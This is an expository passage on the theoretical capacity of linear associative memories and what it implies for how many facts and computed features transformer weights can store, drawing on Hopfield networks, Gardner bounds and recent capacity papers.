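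If the vectors are random, the right value has a score of about 1. The score of a wrong value uⱼ is mainly the sum of (uⱼ·uₖ)(vₖ·vᵢ) over the stored pairs, so each pair affects the score only to the extent that it resembles both the key and uⱼ. Each overlap has a variance of about 1/d, so each product has a variance of about 1/d², and the n products together have a variance of n/d². The crosstalk variance in a Hopfield network is larger, at P/N, because each pattern contributes only one random overlap.

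The highest of the n wrong scores is about √(2 ln n)·√n/d. The right value wins if this is below 1, which requires

d² > 2n ln n.

The number of associations is therefore proportional to the number of weights, d², apart from a logarithmic factor. With 1,000 dimensions, the weights can store about 46,500 associations, compared with 138 patterns in a Hopfield network of 1,000 neurons.

The linear memory stores many more items than a Hopfield network because it only has to pick the right item from a list, while a Hopfield network has to reproduce all 1,000 entries of its pattern. With 13,000 pairs in 1,000 dimensions, the crosstalk in W vᵢ is more than three times as long as the right value, and the cosine between W vᵢ and the right value is only about 0.27. That is enough to identify the right value, because a random vector's cosine with W vᵢ is around 0.03. *Understanding Factual Recall in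 Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) gives the same reason for the difference between d and d².

The key and value vectors are stored outside the matrix. For 46,500 pairs, they contain 93 million numbers, while the matrix has one million weights. Nichani and colleagues treat these vectors as shared by a larger network, which also uses them for many other tasks.

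### From a typical key to every key

The estimate of 2n ln n applies to a typical key. The right score also varies, with a standard deviation of √n/d, so among n keys the lowest right score is about 1 − √(2 ln n)·√n/d. This exceeds the highest wrong score only if d² is above 8n ln n. With 1,000 dimensions, the number of associations falls to about 13,200.

Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026) proved in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* that the sum of outer products recalls every association if d² is above 8n ln n, and that a better matrix can do so if d² is above 2n ln n. The better matrix stores all the pairs as outer products in most of the dimensions, and uses the remaining dimensions to strengthen only the few whose correct value doesn't score far enough above the others.

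They also proved that no matrix can recall every association if d² is below 2n ln n. A matrix that did would make the right score minus the wrong score positive in every comparison. But below the threshold, these differences, each multiplied by a fixed positive number, add up to zero for every matrix, so they can't all be positive.

Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, found the same threshold by calculating a Gardner volume. They simplified the problem by giving each key its own list of wrong values, then used the replica method. Their calculation also shows that the best matrix outperforms a sum of outer products by giving nearly all the right values about the same score, just above the highest wrong one, so that none scores far lower. In matrices trained by gradient descent, the right values' scores clustered in the same way.

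The trained matrices stored somewhat more than the threshold predicts, because the capacity approaches its limit slowly. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture that the requirement is closer to n(2 ln n − 3 ln ln n), which fits their simulations well. With 1,000 dimensions, this formula raises the predicted number of associations from 46,500 to about 67,000.

### Gardner's formula for a whole matrix

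The threshold of 2n ln n also follows from Gardner's bound for sparse patterns, if we treat the d² entries of the matrix as the weights of one large perceptron. Each combination of a key and a value is then an example, which the perceptron must classify as a match or not. There are n² examples, and a fraction f = 1/n of them are matches. Setting n²/d² equal to 1/(2f ln(1/f)) gives d² = 2n ln n. The bound wasn't guaranteed to apply, because the examples are built from only 2n vectors and so aren't independent, but it gives exactly the threshold that Barnfield and colleagues proved.

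Gardner's formula for balanced patterns appears as well if we relax the error criterion. Barnfield and colleagues considered a memory in which the right value only has to beat the average of the strongest wrong values, for example the top tenth of them. This guarantees that the right value is in the top tenth of the list, where a later step of computation could pick it out. For this criterion, they derived a limit of

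n/d² = 1/⟨[u + κ]₊²⟩,

where u is a standard normal random number and κ is the average of the top share of such numbers. Gardner's capacity for patterns stored with a margin κ has the same form. Evaluating it for different shares gives:

| The right value must beat the average of | κ | Associations per weight |
|---|---|---|
| The top 1% of wrong values | 2.67 | 0.12 |
| The top 10% | 1.75 | 0.25 |
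| The top half | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Nearly all of them | close to 0 | close to 2 |

These limits have no logarithm, but they allow a vanishing fraction of the keys to fail. Training matrices with 400 dimensions gave a transition close to the predicted one at each share tested. If only the strongest wrong value counts, κ is about √(2 ln n) and the formula again gives d² ≈ 2n ln n, although the proof does not cover this case.

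### Facts in transformers

*Scaling Laws for Associative Memories* (Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti, 2023) models a transformer's inner layers as sums of outer products, as *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) had done, and calculates how the error depends on the amount of data and the number of parameters. *A Tale of Tails* (2024) explains that the outer products in this model can have different strengths, so the memory learns some associations faster than others. Giving the same strength to every association that appeared in the training data, however often, achieves the best error rate possible with random vectors.

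Giorlandino and colleagues point out that this earlier work considered many keys but only a few values, which changes the capacity. When many keys share a value, each adds to that value's score according to how closely it resembles the key being looked up. Each contribution has a variance of 1/d instead of 1/d², so the capacity grows only as d. With two values, the answer depends on the matrix only through a single vector of d numbers, the difference between the two values multiplied by W. The memory is then an ordinary perceptron and can store at most 2d random associations, however many weights the matrix has.

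Nichani and colleagues studied the case with many values, which is closer to recalling facts such as the year of George Washington's birth. In their artificial task, a text contains a subject and a relation, such as a country and the word "capital", scattered among irrelevant words. The model has to find both and give the answer. They proved that, under some conditions on the layer's dimensions, a one-layer transformer can answer every such question if its attention heads have about as many weights as there are facts, up to logarithmic factors.

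The transformer can instead store the facts in its multilayer perceptron (MLP), which passes each position's vector through a hidden layer. In this construction, the hidden layer raises the overlaps between keys to a higher power, as in a dense associative memory, which suppresses crosstalk from the wrong keys. But the number of facts the transformer can store still grows only in proportion to the number of weights, up to logarithmic factors. When Nichani and colleagues trained linear and MLP memories, the largest number of associations the memories could recall with at least 99% accuracy grew the same way.

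The paper also analyses how a simplified attention layer learns the task. The layer first learns which answers go with each relation and only later connects them to the subjects. Early in training, it would respond to a question about a country's capital by guessing among all the capitals it has seen.

A matrix doesn't need full rank to store many facts. Writing W as the product of a d × d/4 matrix and a d/4 × d matrix halves the number of weights but, by the formula of Giorlandino and colleagues, lowers the capacity by only 38%. They proved that the original problem can reach this capacity, but they proved that it is the maximum only for the simplified version with separate lists.

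### Recalling the whole value

Some uses of a memory require the stored vector itself, not just its place in a list. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometry-Based Capacity Theory for Finite-Feature Associative Memory*, calculated how closely a sum of outer products reproduces a value. Before storage, their memory turns each key into R numbers by means of random nonlinear functions. If Kᵢⱼ is the similarity of two keys when R is very large, the cosine between the recalled and the stored value is about

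1/√(1 + (N − 1)/R + Σ Kᵢⱼ²),

where N is the number of stored pairs and the sum is over all j ≠ i. With dissimilar keys, a cosine of 0.95 requires R to be about 9.3 times N. A memory with 1,000 key dimensions can then store only about 108 pairs, however many dimensions the values have. By this criterion the capacity is proportional to the length of the keys, as in a Hopfield network, and not to the number of weights.

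The last term in the formula doesn't shrink as R grows. If a key has a similarity of 0.1 with each of 100 others, the squared similarities sum to 1 and the cosine can't exceed 0.71, even with unlimited dimensions. Correlated patterns cause the same problem in a Hopfield network. Zhang and colleagues found it in collections of medical scans, where storing many adjacent slices from a few patients gave worse recall than storing the same number of images from more patients. When the values are also correlated, crosstalk can help or harm, depending on whether similar keys have similar values.

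### Two bits per parameter

Choosing one of n values takes log₂ n bits, so at the threshold of 2n ln n weights, a linear associative memory stores 1/(2 ln 2), or 0.72, bits per weight. This is the same limit as for sparse patterns, as expected if each association is a sparse set of yes-or-no answers. The plain sum of outer products stores a quarter as much if every key must retrieve the right value. At 1,000 dimensions, the conjectured correction raises the best figure to about 1.1 bits per weight.

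Measurements on trained language models give higher values. Allen-Zhu and Li (*Physics of Language Models*, 2024) trained models of different sizes on synthetic facts and found that the models stored about 2 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues (2025) measured how much random data a model could memorise and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter.

The first figure equals Gardner's bound for balanced patterns, probably by coincidence. Her bound of 2 bits applies to a single neuron that learns random yes-or-no labels, half of them yes. A fact usually has many possible answers, which lowers the bound to 0.72 bits in the closest model with a known limit. The bound also changes with the kind of neuron and weight, as it did for threshold-linear neurons and one-bit weights.

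Gardner's bound also does not apply to a network with several layers, as the figure of 3.6 bits shows. Nichani and colleagues cite constructions that memorise N labels with only about √N parameters, by using about √N bits of precision in each. The number of bits per parameter can be very large if precision is unlimited. In practice it depends on the precision, the architecture and how well training uses the weights, so there is no reason to expect it to be exactly 2. The more meaningful agreement between the theory and Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments is that the amount stored grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

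### Computing new features

A network's weights also determine which features it computes. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) asked how many neurons a network needs to compute features when the inputs, the neurons and the outputs are all in superposition. One task is to rearrange m features, so that each input feature activates a different, prescribed output feature. Another is to compute m chosen conjunctions, each active when two particular input features are both active.

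Their lower bound comes from counting the m! ways to rearrange m features. A network with a fixed architecture needs different parameters for each arrangement, so its parameters must contain at least log₂(m!) bits, or roughly m log₂ m. If each parameter has a fixed number of bits and the network has a fixed number of layers with n² weights each, m can be at most of order n²/ln n. The argument holds for any activation function, and even if only two features are active at a time. Adler and Shavit extended it to networks that make errors on some inputs.

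To see how this differs from representing features, suppose 10 features are active at a time and each weight has 8 bits. By the earlier formula for the best threshold, reading a million features takes about 550 dimensions, and reading ten billion takes about 800. By the counting bound, rearranging a million features with one square matrix takes at least 1,500 neurons, and rearranging ten billion takes at least 200,000.

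Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that compute chosen conjunctions without errors. If only a few features are active at a time, these networks use on the order of √m·ln m neurons, which is close to the lower bound. If each input affects only a few outputs, the network assigns each output a group of neurons that receives the inputs for that output, and these groups overlap. They report that later work found the same technique in small networks trained by gradient descent.

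The crosstalk calculation also shows why rearranging features is harder than reading them. A linear associative memory can rearrange features if its keys are the old directions and its values are the new ones. With k active features, the crosstalk variance is k/d when we read them directly, but about km/d² after they pass through the matrix, if m is much larger than d. The variance is larger because the matrix contains a rule for each of the m features, while the activation vector contains only the k active ones. In a layer with 1,000 dimensions and a million features, 10 of them active at a time, the standard deviation rises from 0.1 to 3.2, far above the signal of 1.

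### Every conjunction at once

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a task that seems harder but needs fewer neurons. The network computes the conjunction of every pair of m features, which gives about m²/2 outputs. Each hidden neuron connects to a random subset of the inputs and switches on if at least two of them are active. The average of the neurons that connect to both features a and b indicates whether both are active.

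Suppose there are 10,000 hidden neurons and each connects to 5% of the features. About 25 neurons then connect to both a and b. If both features are active, all 25 switch on and their average output is about 1. If a and some other feature c are active but b is not, only the neurons that also connect to c switch on, typically one of the 25, so the average is about 0.05.

If the inputs are not in superposition, the number of hidden neurons needed grows only as a power of ln m. For inputs in superposition, the paper's abstract gives about m^(2/3) neurons, while its main theorem gives about √m, both up to logarithmic factors. Both counts are far below the number of outputs, m²/2.

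This doesn't contradict the counting bound, which comes from the number of different tasks the weights must be able to specify, because computing every pair is a single task. Hänni and colleagues proved that a wide enough layer with random weights computes all the conjunctions, so the hidden weights don't need to store anything about particular pairs. That information is in the readout, which needs a separate vector for each pair. For circuits with particular gates, their networks of width d could imitate circuits of width about d^1.5, below the limit of order d²/ln d.

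Li and colleagues left out the hidden layer and asked how many dimensions a layer needs if a separate threshold unit reads each conjunction directly from the activation vector. For very sparse features, it needs between 2k ln m and 16k ln m. The lower value applies if the units use the best bias and all of them must be right on a typical input, and the higher value applies if the bias is fixed halfway between one and two active features and the expected number of errors must approach zero. At best, then, reading all the conjunctions takes no more dimensions than reading the features themselves, to leading order. But for a million features, it takes 500 billion units, each with its own d weights.

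### What the number of weights limits

The earlier counting argument for pairwise connections lets us compare these results with the patterns in a Hopfield network. Dividing the roughly N² bits that N² weights can store by the bits each item needs gives the number of items:

| Stored in N² weights | Bits per item, up to a constant | Number of items |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced patterns | N | of order N |
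| Patterns with ln N active neurons | (ln N)² | of order (N/ln N)² |
| Associations between keys and values | ln N | of order N²/ln N |
| Chosen computed features | ln N | at most of order N²/ln N |

The number of patterns in a very sparse memory, (N/ln N)², therefore differs from Adler and Shavit's number of features, n²/ln n, only because a pattern has to specify about ln N neurons, while a computed feature has to specify only one or two inputs. In this respect, facts and computed features match stored patterns more closely than represented features do.

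The limits still have different origins. Crosstalk limits the capacities of the memories, and the threshold of Barnfield and colleagues holds even for weights of unlimited precision. The bound of Adler and Shavit would disappear if each weight could hold any number of bits, and it doesn't involve crosstalk. The two approaches give the same scaling because crosstalk limits how much information a simple readout can recover from each weight, just as finite precision limits how much the weight can hold.

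An activation vector only has to identify which k of the m features are active on the current input, which takes about k log₂(m/k) bits. Because m appears only inside the logarithm, it can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. The weights, by contrast, have to contain something about every feature the network uses, whether or not it is active.
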